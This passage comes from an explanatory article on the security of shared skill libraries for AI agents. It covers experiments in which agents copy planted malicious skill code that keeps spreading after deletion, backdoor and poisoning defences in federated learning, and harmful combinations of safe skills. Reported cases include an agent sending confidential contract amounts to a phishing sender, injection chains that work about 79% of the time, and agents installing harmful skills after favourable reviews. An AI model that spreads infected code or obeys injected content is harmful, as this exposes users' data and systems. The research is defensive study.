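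Larger models were not consistently safer or more dangerous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest, had the highest copying rate, while MiniMax-M2.7, the second largest, tied for the lowest. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8% to 24.6% and MiniMax's rose from 20.3% to 30.7%. How often a model copies seems to depend heavily on how well the planted skills suit the task. When Wu and colleagues aimed the planted skills at one narrow kind of task, Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote infected skills on 13 of 15 such tasks. However, it also reproduced harmless code from the same skills on 7 of the 15, so it was already inclined to copy on these tasks.

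A single planted skill was enough to make DeepSeek write infected skills on 19.6% of tasks. Eight raised the rate to 41.8%, but sixteen raised it only to 43.1%, because with eight, most tasks that could retrieve a planted skill already did. Cutting the number of ordinary skills from 232 to 64 raised the rate with eight planted skills to 60.1%. A small company library could therefore be more exposed than a large one if the same few harmful skills got into both.

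Several conditions in the experiment favoured spread:

- The agents had to write a tool for every task. Many agents in ordinary use would reuse an existing skill or finish the job without saving one. These agents could read the retrieved skills but not run them, so imitation was the only way to benefit from them.
- The researchers selected tasks that mentioned programming tools of the kind the planted skills offered. On all 500 tasks in the collection, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%, and on the 347 that the selection had left out, it was 18.7%.
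- The planted skills had features that encouraged copying. Without them, DeepSeek still copied the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks, about as often as it copied harmless code when there was no attack (13.7%).

The unselected rate of 25.8% is a better starting point for a mixed workload than 41.8%, though it still assumes that the agent writes a tool every time. The 11.1% rate is in some ways more worrying because it suggests that an agent can pass on harmful code simply by copying code, without special encouragement. If that holds for unsafe skills from honest contributors, careless code could spread the same way without anyone intending it.

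Wu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek inside two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, and got rates similar to those in their simpler test program. Rewriting the planted skills in two other programming languages made almost no difference. They tested only code skills, not SKILL.md folders, so it is unknown how often an agent would carry a harmful sentence from one such folder into another.

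### After the planted skills are gone

Wu and colleagues tested whether deleting a malicious skill, the usual response, is enough. They let each model's library evolve over several rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and then the researchers replaced a random half of the library, except the planted skills, with skills the agent had just written. After the first round, they deleted the eight planted skills and ran five more rounds.

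Three of the six models stayed infected. Qwen3-Coder-Next did worst, writing infected skills on about 35% of tasks at the start and 68% in the last round. It reached 66.7% in a parallel run where the planted skills stayed in the library, so removing them did not lower its infection rate. Gemma 4's rate rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral Small 2's stayed close to where it started. GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell by half, and only DeepSeek's and MiniMax's dropped almost to zero.

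DeepSeek's recovery is surprising, because it had copied more than any other model in the single-round test. The difference seems to come from the kind of tool each model wrote. Qwen and Gemma tended to write general-purpose helpers that kept matching new tasks, and infected skills were among the five retrieved for about 65% of tasks. DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote tools for the specific problem, and neither retrieved an infected skill it had written in any of its 765 tasks across the five later rounds.

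An infected skill also has more chances to multiply in a system that rewrites much of its library every night than in one that changes slowly. In further runs with DeepSeek, the researchers varied the share of the library replaced each round while the planted skills stayed in place. When they replaced a quarter, infection never grew beyond its single-round level. At half, it levelled off at about 53% of tasks. At three quarters, it reached 60.1% after five rounds and was still rising.

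### A reproduction number for skills

Wu and colleagues describe this spread with a branching process, a kind of model that epidemiologists use for the early stages of an outbreak. It treats each infected skill as an individual and asks how many new infected skills it gives rise to, on average, in a round. That average is the reproduction number, the product of three quantities:

**reproduction number = copy rate × retrievals per round × survival rate**

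The copy rate is the chance that an agent reproduces the harmful code after retrieving the skill. Retrievals per round are the number of tasks in a round for which an agent retrieves the skill. The survival rate is the fraction of new skills that enter the next round's library.

Suppose agents copy an infected skill half the time they retrieve it, three tasks retrieve it in each round, and half of all new skills survive. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.75, so one planted skill leads to an average of 0.75 infected skills in the next round and 0.56 in the one after. The total over all rounds, including the planted skill, averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or four infected skills. The chance that any descendants of the planted skill remain in the tenth round is below 6%.

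Now suppose the library keeps three quarters of new skills instead of half, and nothing about the attacker or the agents changes. The reproduction number becomes 0.5 × 3 × 0.75 = 1.125, so each round has 12.5% more infected skills than the last, and after ten rounds there are about 3.2 times as many as at the start. An operator might make this change because keeping more skills seems like a sensible way to improve the library.

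Even when infections grow on average, a particular skill may not spread. An infected skill may go unretrieved in its first round, or the agents that retrieve it may not copy it. If the number of new infections per skill follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.125, a single planted skill has about a 21% chance of starting a lasting chain of infections. With eight planted skills, the chance that at least one does so is about 85%. Publishing many similar skills therefore makes it less likely that all of an attacker's skills die out by chance, even if a few would be enough to reach most tasks.

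Because the three quantities multiply, a low value for any one of them can stop the spread. For example, an agent that copies everything it reads poses little danger if no agent retrieves its copies. In the model, this is why DeepSeek could recover despite its high copy rate. But the model's predictions for individual language models were mostly wrong.

### Where the model went wrong

Wu and colleagues used the first round to estimate the three quantities for each of the six models, then compared the prediction with what happened after they removed the planted skills. The observed figure is the average factor by which the share of tasks that produced an infected skill changed each round, so a value above 1 means the share grew.

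| Model | Copy rate | Retrievals per round | Survival rate | Predicted reproduction number | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.145 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.035 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.871 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.496 |
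| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.457 |

The branching-process model predicted that infection would grow in all six, but it grew only in Qwen and Gemma, and far more slowly than predicted. Part of that gap was unavoidable because Qwen started with infected skills on about 35% of tasks, and that share can't multiply by more than about 1.24 each round for five rounds without passing 100%. A branching process suits the start of an outbreak, when infected skills are rare, and these libraries were well past that stage after one round.

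The more serious problem is that the researchers measured retrievals for each infected skill separately, by adding it alone to the original library and counting the tasks that would retrieve it. In the real test, dozens of infected skills competed with one another and with everything else the agent had written. Qwen wrote 53 infected skills in the first round, of which about 48 would survive into the next library. At 18.25 retrievals each, those 48 would need about 880 retrieval slots. A round has only 765, five for each of 153 tasks, and ordinary skills compete for them too. The formula also treats each retrieval as a separate chance to produce a new skill, although a task that retrieves three infected skills still produces only one.

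This crowding reduced retrievals for every model, and for DeepSeek and MiniMax it reduced them to zero. Tested alone, one of DeepSeek's infected skills matched an average of 12.3 tasks, giving a predicted reproduction number of 5.51. In the evolving library, other skills always matched those tasks better. Without retrievals, the reproduction number is zero no matter how readily DeepSeek copies. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models' own uninfected skills were retrieved instead, but leave this for later work to test. They did check whether agents copy less readily from infected skills written by an agent rather than by the attacker. In the four models that still retrieved such skills, the copy rate was 1.01 to 1.44 times the original rate, so reduced copying is an unlikely explanation.

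Operators will therefore find the formula more useful for seeing what to reduce than for forecasting an outbreak. A forecast would need retrieval counts from the live library, updated as new skills arrive. Operators also can't depend on crowding for protection, since it protected DeepSeek and MiniMax only because their tools were so specific. A shared library has good reason to prefer general skills because more of its members can use them, but skills of this kind also kept Qwen's infection going.

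Only one model wrote to each library in these tests. In a pool like FederatedSkill's, where different models contribute, a model that writes general tools could add an infected skill that then reaches a model that copies readily. DeepSeek's own infected copies stopped spreading because no task retrieved them, but DeepSeek would still be exposed to infected skills written by Qwen.

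## How sharing skills differs from averaging gradients

Many federated learning defences against poisoned contributions depend on how the server combines what its clients send. The server averages numbers, which weakens each contribution, while a skill library usually keeps each contribution whole. These defences are still a natural place to look for protection, because researchers in federated learning have studied poisoned contributions for much longer than anyone has shared agent skills.

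### What averaging does to one contribution

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard rule, federated averaging. In each round, clients train the current model by following gradients (the directions in which the model's numbers should change to reduce its errors), and the server combines the results:

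**new model = sum over clients of (client's training examples ÷ all training examples) × client's model**

Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 scans, so their weights in the average are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If one of the model's numbers is 2.0 at the first hospital after training, 1.0 at the second and 1.5 at the third, its value in the joint model is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. The server does the same for every other number in the model.

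The rule can also be written in terms of updates, where an update is the model a client returns minus the one it received. The new model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates. With 100 equal contributors, the server divides each update by 100, but an attacker can offset this by sending a larger update.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) therefore clips the updates. An update's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its changes, and clipping shrinks any update longer than a chosen limit to that limit. If the limit is 1 and there are 100 equal contributors, one contributor's own update adds at most 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01 to the average. More generally, the bound is the limit divided by the fraction of contributors sampled times the total weight of all contributors. The method also caps the weight a contributor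 can gain by reporting many examples.

This bound was meant to protect privacy, because a model that barely changes when one person joins reveals little about that person. It limits an attacker's influence equally well, whatever the attacker sends, so the server doesn't have to identify a malicious contributor or even suspect that one exists.

### Why the bound protects less than it seems

The 0.01 figure applies to one account in one round. If an attacker pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds, the pushes can add up to 1, unless honest updates counteract them. Ten Sybil identities among the 100 contributors can move the average by 0.1 in one round. *MPAF* (2022) found that fake clients could still reduce a model's accuracy when the server used both clipping and a robust aggregation rule.

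Without clipping, an update 100 times as long as the limit would move the average by 1. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. In each round, one of the 30 clients was an attacker who wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits, but a limit of 5 did not. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit had to be fairly close to the length of honest updates.

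This attack is a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only under a particular trigger. Backdoors are a problem for averaging because the bound limits only how far the model's numbers move, and a small change may be enough to alter the model's response to one rare input without reducing its general accuracy.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reported less encouraging results for clipping. Even with clipping and added random noise, a backdoor worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The results probably differ partly because Sun and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack, and those clients' updates repeatedly moved the model back towards the right answer. Averaging seems to protect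 best when honest contributors have data covering the behaviour the attacker wants to change.

### A library as a union

Averaging also requires contributions that have a meaningful midpoint. McMahan, Moore and colleagues trained two small digit-reading models on separate data and averaged them. The average was better than either model when both had started from the same random numbers, but much worse when they had started from different ones. Skills have no midpoint. If one skill has an agent keep the original spreadsheet and another has it delete the file, a library can't store an instruction halfway between them.

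A registry simply stores both. In mathematical terms, its library is a union:

**library = contributor 1's skills ∪ contributor 2's skills ∪ … ∪ contributor N's skills**

Adding another contributor leaves every existing skill exactly as it was. A harmful skill keeps its full strength, and what varies is how often an agent uses it:

**chance that a skill affects a task = chance that it is retrieved × chance that the agent follows it once retrieved**

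Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, divide the process more finely into retrieving a skill, loading it and applying it. An agent may see a skill's description without opening the skill, or open it and then ignore its advice. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that records use separately from retrieval, linking the version of the skill an agent used to the record of the task. An operator needs such records to estimate the two chances from real work.

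Suppose a company has a library of 10,000 skills, one of them poisoned. The poisoned skill's description matches only one kind of task, turning supplier invoices into a payment file. The company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a month, and 1,000 of those are of this kind.

Tests of ordinary skills give rough values for the chances that a skill is retrieved and then followed. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents search a collection of 34,198 skills. The best search method placed 65.5% of the skills written for a task among its top five results. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to find skills this way, it loaded at least one in 44% of its runs. If the poisoned skill is retrieved for 65.5% of the invoice tasks and followed in 44% of those cases, it affects about 288 tasks a month (0.655 × 0.44 × 1,000). The real number could be higher or lower, because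 these rates come from harmless skills and an agent may load a skill without following it.

The poisoned skill makes up 0.01% of the library but affects 0.58% of all tasks and 29% of invoice tasks. By comparison, a clipped update from one of 10,000 equal contributors could move an average by no more than 0.0001. A general quality check could easily miss the skill, because a random sample of 500 tasks would contain about ten invoice tasks, and the skill would affect about three of them.

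Suppose contributors now add another 10,000 honest skills, none of them about invoices. If search works as well as before, the poisoned skill still affects about 288 tasks. If they instead add nine honest invoice skills that match equally well, and the agent picks one of the ten at random, the poisoned skill's use falls to about a tenth of what it was. Honest skills in a union therefore dilute a poisoned one only if they compete for the same tasks, so an operator can't rely on the library's overall size to dilute a specialised skill that has no rivals.

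Search doesn't work as well in a large library. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) gave a Gemini agent progressively larger pools of skills and checked which ones it opened. As the pool grew, the share of opened skills that the benchmark listed as right for the task fell from 16.9% to 0.7%, although the agent's success rate stayed at around 36% to 39%. Crowding could make the agent less likely to open a harmful skill on the tasks it was written for. But the agent was mostly opening skills meant for something else, so it might also open the invoice skill during work that has nothing to do with invoices.

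Whether agents then reject an unsuitable skill seems to depend on the model. In Su and colleagues' tests, with a collection of 26,262 skills, agents loaded skills at similar rates whether or not the search results included the right one. They were also no more likely to load a skill for a task they couldn't do without one. Claude Opus 4.6 was more selective in Liu, Ji and colleagues' tests, loading skills in 62% of runs when given skills written for the task, but in only 16% when it had to search a collection that contained no such skills. Kimi K2.5, running in a different agent program, loaded skills in 86% of runs when given the right ones. The same poisoned skill could therefore do quite different amounts of damage to two members of one pool.

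### When an evolver rewrites the contributions

A union describes a registry well, but SkillClaw and FederatedSkill also have an evolver that rewrites what contributors send. An evolver can keep one contributor's sentence word for word, discard the advice of 99 others, or write a rule that nobody proposed, so the result is neither a union nor an average. Ma and colleagues say SkillClaw's evolver uses open-ended reasoning instead of predefined update rules. This helps it deal with unfamiliar failures but leaves no formula for calculating one contributor's influence.

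An evolver has no known equivalent of the 0.01 bound. Experiments can measure how often a particular attack succeeds against a particular model, but the result may differ for another model or a better attack. Chen and colleagues found with SkillClaw that even the attacker's share of the pool is a poor guide.

A server can limit changes to a shared model even when a language model decides how to combine the clients' updates. In *FedReason*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 examine clients' model weights and write a short program to combine them. In every round, the server checks whether the new model has moved more than ten times as far as the longest client update. If it has, the server discards it and uses federated averaging instead. This limit is loose, but the server can enforce it without evaluating Claude's reasoning.

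Text has no comparable measure of distance. Removing the word "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may not change the meaning in any way that matters. A server therefore couldn't limit the harm by capping how many words an evolver changes in one night.

An evolver can also cause harm by keeping a behaviour from the contributed records but dropping the conditions under which it was appropriate. *SkillPoison* (2026) studies attacks that work this way, in which every record is a genuine success. A reviewer who checked each record separately might find nothing wrong.

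Rewriting can also lose useful material even when all contributors are honest. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (2025) compared joining several clients' prompts end to end, which resembles a union, with having a language model summarise them. On multi-step arithmetic, the joined prompts gave 69% accuracy and the summary 55%. On a simpler counting task, the difference was only two points. But joined prompts grow longer with every client, so a large pool needs some way to select or condense them.

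Selection offers a middle course. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp, 2026), every client answers the same public prompts. The server groups answers with similar meanings and picks the one closest to the centre of the largest group for all clients to train on. One client with an unusual answer can't outvote a large group that agrees. But the chosen answer is a single client's unaltered text, including any detail the others didn't share. The method also needs many answers to the same question, whereas a skill library often has only one contributor who knows how to do a particular job.

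### The two kinds of sharing compared

| | Averaged model updates | Shared skills |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the contribution | A long list of numbers | Instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can act on directly |
| Way of combining | A fixed formula, the weighted average | A union in a registry; open-ended rewriting where there is an evolver |
| Dilution | With 100 equal contributors and a clipping limit of 1, at most 0.01 per contributor per round | In a union, only through competition for the same tasks; no known bound for an evolver |
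| Readability | Low, though analysis can reveal some traits of a client | High for instructions; scripts and outside downloads take more work |
| Attribution to a contributor | Only if the server keeps separate updates and knows who sent them | Direct for an unchanged upload; needs a detailed log after rewriting |
| Testing in isolation | Possible for a client's whole model if the server has suitable test data | Possible for each skill, on tasks chosen to expose a fault |
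| Deletion | Retraining, or an approximate correction to the weights | Removal of the entry, though copies and rewritten versions may remain |
| Effects of combination | Updates to the same numbers reinforce or cancel one another | Skills can interfere with one another or do harm only together |
| Reproduction through agents' own output | Possible if clients train on what the shared model produces | Possible whenever agents write new skills based on old ones |

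Sharing skills dilutes a poisoned contribution less than averaging gradients does, but it makes most of a defender's next steps easier, partly because people can read skills. Two researchers checked every skill that the search in *MalSkills* flagged. They couldn't have done the same with hundreds of gradients, each a list of several million numbers. Reading a skill isn't always enough, though, because some verdicts depended on what the skill would later download.

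Model updates aren't completely opaque either. In FedReason's tests on image recognition, Claude could infer from a client's weights which kinds of image that client had seen. When three of ten clients reversed and enlarged their updates, it excluded all three from the first round. That attack is crude, though, and the system could also test possible combinations on 500 labelled images. In one run without feedback from those images, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 38.8%. Claude couldn't reliably tell from the weights alone what a combined model would do.

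A skill is also easier to trace to its contributor than a gradient update, partly because federated learning was designed to make tracing unnecessary. McMahan, Moore and colleagues recommend that the server discard each update after applying it, and they note that it doesn't need the sender's identity. Sun and colleagues add that the server can't inspect any single update under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined result. These measures protect privacy well but leave investigators little evidence. By contrast, the log that Yang and colleagues built into FederatedSkill lets an auditor trace each changed file back to a patch.

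The largest difference is in deletion. An operator who finds a bad skill can mark that version as retired, and in the system that *Learning by Doing* describes, search will then never return it, however well it matches a task. Removing a bad update from a trained model is harder. If a server at round 50 detects a bad update from round 10, subtracting it isn't enough, even if the server kept a copy, because clients calculated every later update from a model that already contained it. The sure remedy is to go back to round 9 and train again without that client. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues mention a quicker alternative, approximate machine unlearning, which edits the weights to remove the influence of selected training data, though some influence may remain.

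These advantages are greatest while a skill stays as its contributor wrote it. Once an evolver has merged it with other material, or agents have copied parts of it into their own tools, a defender must find every version derived from it for deletion to work, as Wu and colleagues' copying experiments showed. A shared library can therefore have the drawbacks of both methods, because contributions arrive at full strength and are hard to remove.

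### Fed-SE, where agents share weights

Some agents learn from one another without exchanging skills, and in those systems the defences of federated learning apply directly. In *Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), each client's agent practises in its own private environment, such as an online shop, a maze or a word game. The client uses the successful attempts to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model whose main weights stay fixed. It sends only the adapter to the server, which takes a plain average of all the adapters and returns it to every client for the next round.

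Across five environments, Fed-SE reached an average success rate of 66%, compared with 56% for federated averaging on fixed examples and 53% for agents trained alone. Giving more weight to clients with more successes lowered its success rate to 59.8%, probably because easy environments produced more successes and dominated the average. Equal weights also prevent a client from gaining influence by claiming more successes than it had, although the experiment didn't set out to test this security benefit.

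Chen, Shi and colleagues tested no attackers, but a server running Fed-SE could clip the adapters, compare them numerically or replace the average with a robust rule, all without reading any text. Averaging dilutes each contribution less when there are few contributors, though. With one client per environment, each adapter would count for a fifth of the average, so clipping to length 1 would allow a contribution of 0.2 instead of 0.01.

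The bound also changes because of how adapters work. Fed-SE uses LoRA, a common type of adapter that stores each change to the model as the product of two small matrices. As Abourayya and colleagues point out, averaging each matrix separately doesn't give the average of the products. If one client's matrices were the numbers 1 and 1, and another's were 3 and 3, the products would be 1 and 9, with an average of 5. Averaging first gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4. An attacker's matrices therefore get multiplied with honest clients' matrices as well as with each other. If the server clips every matrix to length 1, one of 100 contributors can add up to about 0.02 to the combined change. This is twice the simple bound, but it is still a firm limit, which no evolver offers.

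Harmful behavior could also reproduce in Fed-SE, however. Clients train on the current shared model's successful attempts and keep them for later rounds. If an attacker's update taught the model a harmful habit that didn't stop it from completing tasks, honest clients could record that habit in successful attempts and train on it again. Nobody has measured how likely this is, but a filter that checks only for success would not prevent it.

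Sharing weights also restricts who can join. Yang and colleagues argue that averaging adapters works poorly across different kinds of clients, since the weights in one adapter must correspond to those in another. FederatedSkill's mixed groups ran models from three developers, so they had no matching weights to average, but they could still share written procedures.

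## Harm that appears only when skills are combined

Suppose a company's agent has one skill that reads local files and another that sends messages over the network. The file skill can't send anything and the messaging skill can't open private files, so a reviewer could reasonably approve each one. But an agent with both can read the salary file and send it to a stranger. Skills have an advantage over gradient updates because they can be tested in isolation, but such tests won't reveal this kind of harm.

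In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar pair of skills in a closed test network. One skill read an Outlook inbox, and the other could send email to anyone. The inbox held a message from the finance chief with contract amounts, and a phishing email asking for them. The user asked the agent only to check the emails and handle what was needed. Both skills worked as described, and the agent sent the amounts to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill, the agent refused.

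### Safe skills and safe sets

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of safety using eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment settings, starting programs, using credentials and reading system information. Its policy forbids ten combinations, such as reading files together with sending data.

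- A skill is individually safe if its own capabilities include no forbidden combination.
- A set of skills is safe if the pooled capabilities of all its members include no forbidden combination.

"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. A skill that overwrites every file it can reach would count as safe, because writing files is not forbidden by itself.

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument that doesn't depend on a particular list. They treat a skill as a set of capabilities, and its possible behaviours as every sequence of those capabilities without repeats. Suppose the file skill can find and read files, and the messaging skill can write and send messages. Each skill alone allows four sequences, two with one step and two with two steps. Together, the skills allow 64: 4 with one step, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four. Eight of these were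 possible with the separate skills, and the other 56 are new, including "read, then send".

The 64 sequences include the original eight, so if none of the 64 is harmful, each skill is also safe on its own. But safe skills can still form a harmful combination, because any of the 56 new sequences could be harmful. A reviewer who examines each skill separately will never see those 56.

Spera (2026) had already proved much the same result in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using a smaller example in which two harmless capabilities together enable a forbidden third. Spera notes that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The logic is sound, but it describes real agents only loosely.

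### Where the theory departs from real agents

An agent can use capabilities only in certain orders. To send what it has read, for example, it must see the file skill's output and be able to pass that output to the messaging skill. Li and colleagues' detection tool, KnotScryer, checks for both conditions. Among 1,062 popular ClawHub skills, it found that only 1.48% of the links where one skill's output type suited another's input met both.

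That test may be too strict. The researchers also attacked a random sample of links from a simpler method, which matched types without checking the two conditions, and 18.2% of those runs ended in the harmful action. Both figures are far below the 100% assumed under free ordering.

A sequence of steps also leaves out what the data is and who receives it. Sending a price list to a customer and sending a salary file to a stranger are both "read, then send", so a rule based only on sequences cannot allow one and forbid the other. And because no capability may appear twice in a sequence, the theory omits harms that depend on repetition, such as copying a database a few rows at a time.

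Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of skills with the combined capabilities for an attack usually did not cause harm during ordinary tasks. They picked 560 pairs whose capabilities together covered one of eight kinds of attack, such as stealing credentials. When the prompt described only an ordinary task, the unmodified pairs caused the harm in 17.0% of tests, more than five times the 3.1% rate for randomly chosen pairs.

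The rule that a safe combination has safe parts applies to an agent's capabilities, but not always to its behavior. A test of a sending skill paired with one that removes personal details might find no leak, even though the sending skill leaks data when used alone. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CoSA* that adding randomly chosen, ordinary skills to an agent's pool lowered the share of office tasks in which the agent broke a policy from 31.9% to 26.4%. They tried only one random selection, so the drop may not be typical. Still, an operator shouldn't treat a clean test of a whole set as clearance for each skill in it.

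### How many pairs look dangerous

Wang and colleagues measured how often individually safe skills form unsafe pairs in a real registry. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub and assigned capabilities automatically by searching each skill's code and instructions for fixed text patterns. Of these skills, 869 had a forbidden combination of capabilities on their own, leaving 651 individually safe. The software flagged 47,075 of the 211,575 possible pairs of the remaining skills, or 22.25%. Nearly three quarters of the flagged pairs combined reading files with sending data.

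The 22.25% is the share of skill pairs that are structural candidates, meaning they have the capabilities needed to cause harm together, not the share proven to be vulnerable. The labels behind it are rough. A web address in a skill's code was enough to count as sending data, and a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as using credentials. Switching off the detector for sending data cut the rate by 92%, so the figure depends almost entirely on how many skills appear to use the network.

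Wang and colleagues audited 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each flag, then a human auditor decided whether both capabilities were real and the harm plausible, upholding 39. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all flags were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Because one pair can receive several flags, estimating the share of risky pairs requires assuming that a pair's flags are either all valid or all invalid. Under that assumption, about 4% of the pairs of individually safe skills, or roughly 8,600, carry a plausible risk.

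This estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. Reading files and sending data accounted for 43% of all flags, and the auditor upheld only two of the 20 sampled from these flags. Upholding two more would have raised the overall estimate to about 22.5%. The auditor also saw the models' opinions first, and agreed with them in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. A second person who had not seen those opinions might reach a different figure.

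### Whether flagged pairs cause harm

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on some of the flagged pairs. They chose 13 pairs that together allowed an agent to download a program, save it and run it. They showed the models the text of both skills and asked them directly to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the file in 36 of them. In a stricter repeat with three of the pairs, Haiku issued both commands in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download in eight and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

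The request itself was dangerous, so these results don't show that the skill pairs caused the behaviour. In a further test, the researchers gave the same request to six models from other developers and changed only the installed skills.

| Skills installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from a flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from that pair | 11 of 18 |
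| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| A flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

In the follow-up runs, the six models complied with dangerous requests most often when they had no skills. The runs therefore measured how readily each model obeys such requests, but did not show whether any flagged pair of skills makes an agent more dangerous. The pairs could still have mattered for Haiku, because it was not among the six models and those models gave written answers without using tools.

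*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that combining skills can cause harm. Its 150 cases each pair a skill that only looks for something, such as a device on a network, with another that can act on what it is given. In sandbox tests of nine models, agents caused harm in none of the trials with only the searching skill, 1.4% of those with only the acting skill, and 33.6% of those with both. The requests in the combined trials used ordinary work language and didn't tell the agent to chain the skills.

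The contrast is partly a result of the scoring, because a trial counted only if the agent acted on the target that the searching skill had found. The scoring less easily explains the differences between models. With both skills, Claude Opus 4.5 never caused the harm, while DeepSeek-V4 caused it in 91.5% of trials. An operator who tests a set of skills with one model therefore learns little about how another model will use them.

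Xie and colleagues also found harm that no list of capabilities would predict. In one experiment, a skill for reviewing other skills produced a favourable review of a harmful one, and the agent then decided whether to install it. Five models installed the harmful skill in an average of 1.1% of trials without the review and 83.9% with it. The reviewing skill needs no dangerous capability to have this effect, because it only supplies an opinion.

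Li and colleagues searched for harmful combinations on a much larger scale, running KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub's review had marked clean. It found 612 chains in which material from one skill could lead the agent to misuse another. They tested each chain by placing instructions in outside content that the first skill would read, as in the phishing example, so the attacker didn't have to publish or alter any skill. Across three agent programs and three models, the attack worked 79.2% of the time on average.

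A single-skill scanner from Cisco rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). In most of the others, it rated at least one skill unsafe, so stricter scanning of single skills would catch part of this problem, but operators still wouldn't know which skills are dangerous together. The 612 chains are probably a small part of the total. The simpler method drew about a million links among the popular skills alone, and if 18.2% of runs on a random sample succeeded, KnotScryer must have missed many working chains.

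An attacker can also create such combinations deliberately, by splitting a harmful task among skills that each pass review.

### The cost of checking every pair

Liu, Chen and colleagues' audit of 98,380 skills ran each suspicious skill in a sandbox for up to a minute. A collection of *n* skills contains *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so running every pair for a minute would take that many minutes in total.

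| Collection | Skills | Pairs | Sandbox time at one minute per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills retrieved for one task | 5 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Skills installed on one agent | 20 | 190 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues' individually safe skills | 651 | 211,575 | 147 days |
| The audited collection | 98,380 | 4,839,263,010 | About 9,200 years |

Comparing capability labels takes far less computation than running skills. Wang and colleagues' checker compares a new skill with all 1,520 in their collection in under a millisecond. At that speed, it would check all 4.8 billion pairs in the larger collection in less than an hour. Acting on the results would be harder. If the larger collection resembled theirs, about 42,000 of its skills would be individually safe, and the checker would flag nearly 200 million pairs. At one minute per pair, reviewing them would take one person more than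 1,600 working years.

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used capability labels to look for risky links among 2,500 ClawHub skills and found that the high-risk skills formed one connected network. A large network tends to become connected once its members have only a few links each, so this finding is less alarming than it sounds. Still, it means a registry couldn't solve the problem by removing a handful of bad pairs. Examining every pair wouldn't help much either, since most pairs will never end up in the same agent.

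A registry can label each skill's capabilities separately and publish the labels. The agent's software can then check the installed skills together whenever a user adds a new one. A 20th skill adds only 19 pairs, few enough to test in a sandbox as well as by comparing labels. The software can also pool the labels of all 20 skills to catch forbidden combinations spread over three or more skills, without listing every group of three.

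Wang and colleagues' checker does both kinds of comparison. It pools the labels and warns the user if the new skill completes a forbidden combination. If the combination is critical, such as using credentials and sending data, it blocks the installation instead. It then lists the pairs responsible.

These warnings would often be hard to use. Among 20 individually safe skills chosen at random from the researchers' collection, the checker would flag about 42 of the 190 pairs on average, and by their estimate only about eight would carry a plausible risk. The pooled check can give too few warnings, because it warns only when a combination first appears. Once an agent can read files and send data, adding a tenth skill that sends data triggers no new warning for that combination, even if that skill sends data somewhere much less trustworthy than the other nine do.

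Many agents that use a shared library retrieve skills for each task instead of installing them, so the check has to run when the skills load. Loading five skills means checking ten pairs. In a system like SkillClaw, the check also has to run again after each overnight update, since a revised skill may have gained a capability. Even then, it could miss a harmful combination if the skills are loaded at different times. An agent might save private data to an ordinary working file on Monday, then on Tuesday load a skill that can send data out.

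### Following data from one skill to another

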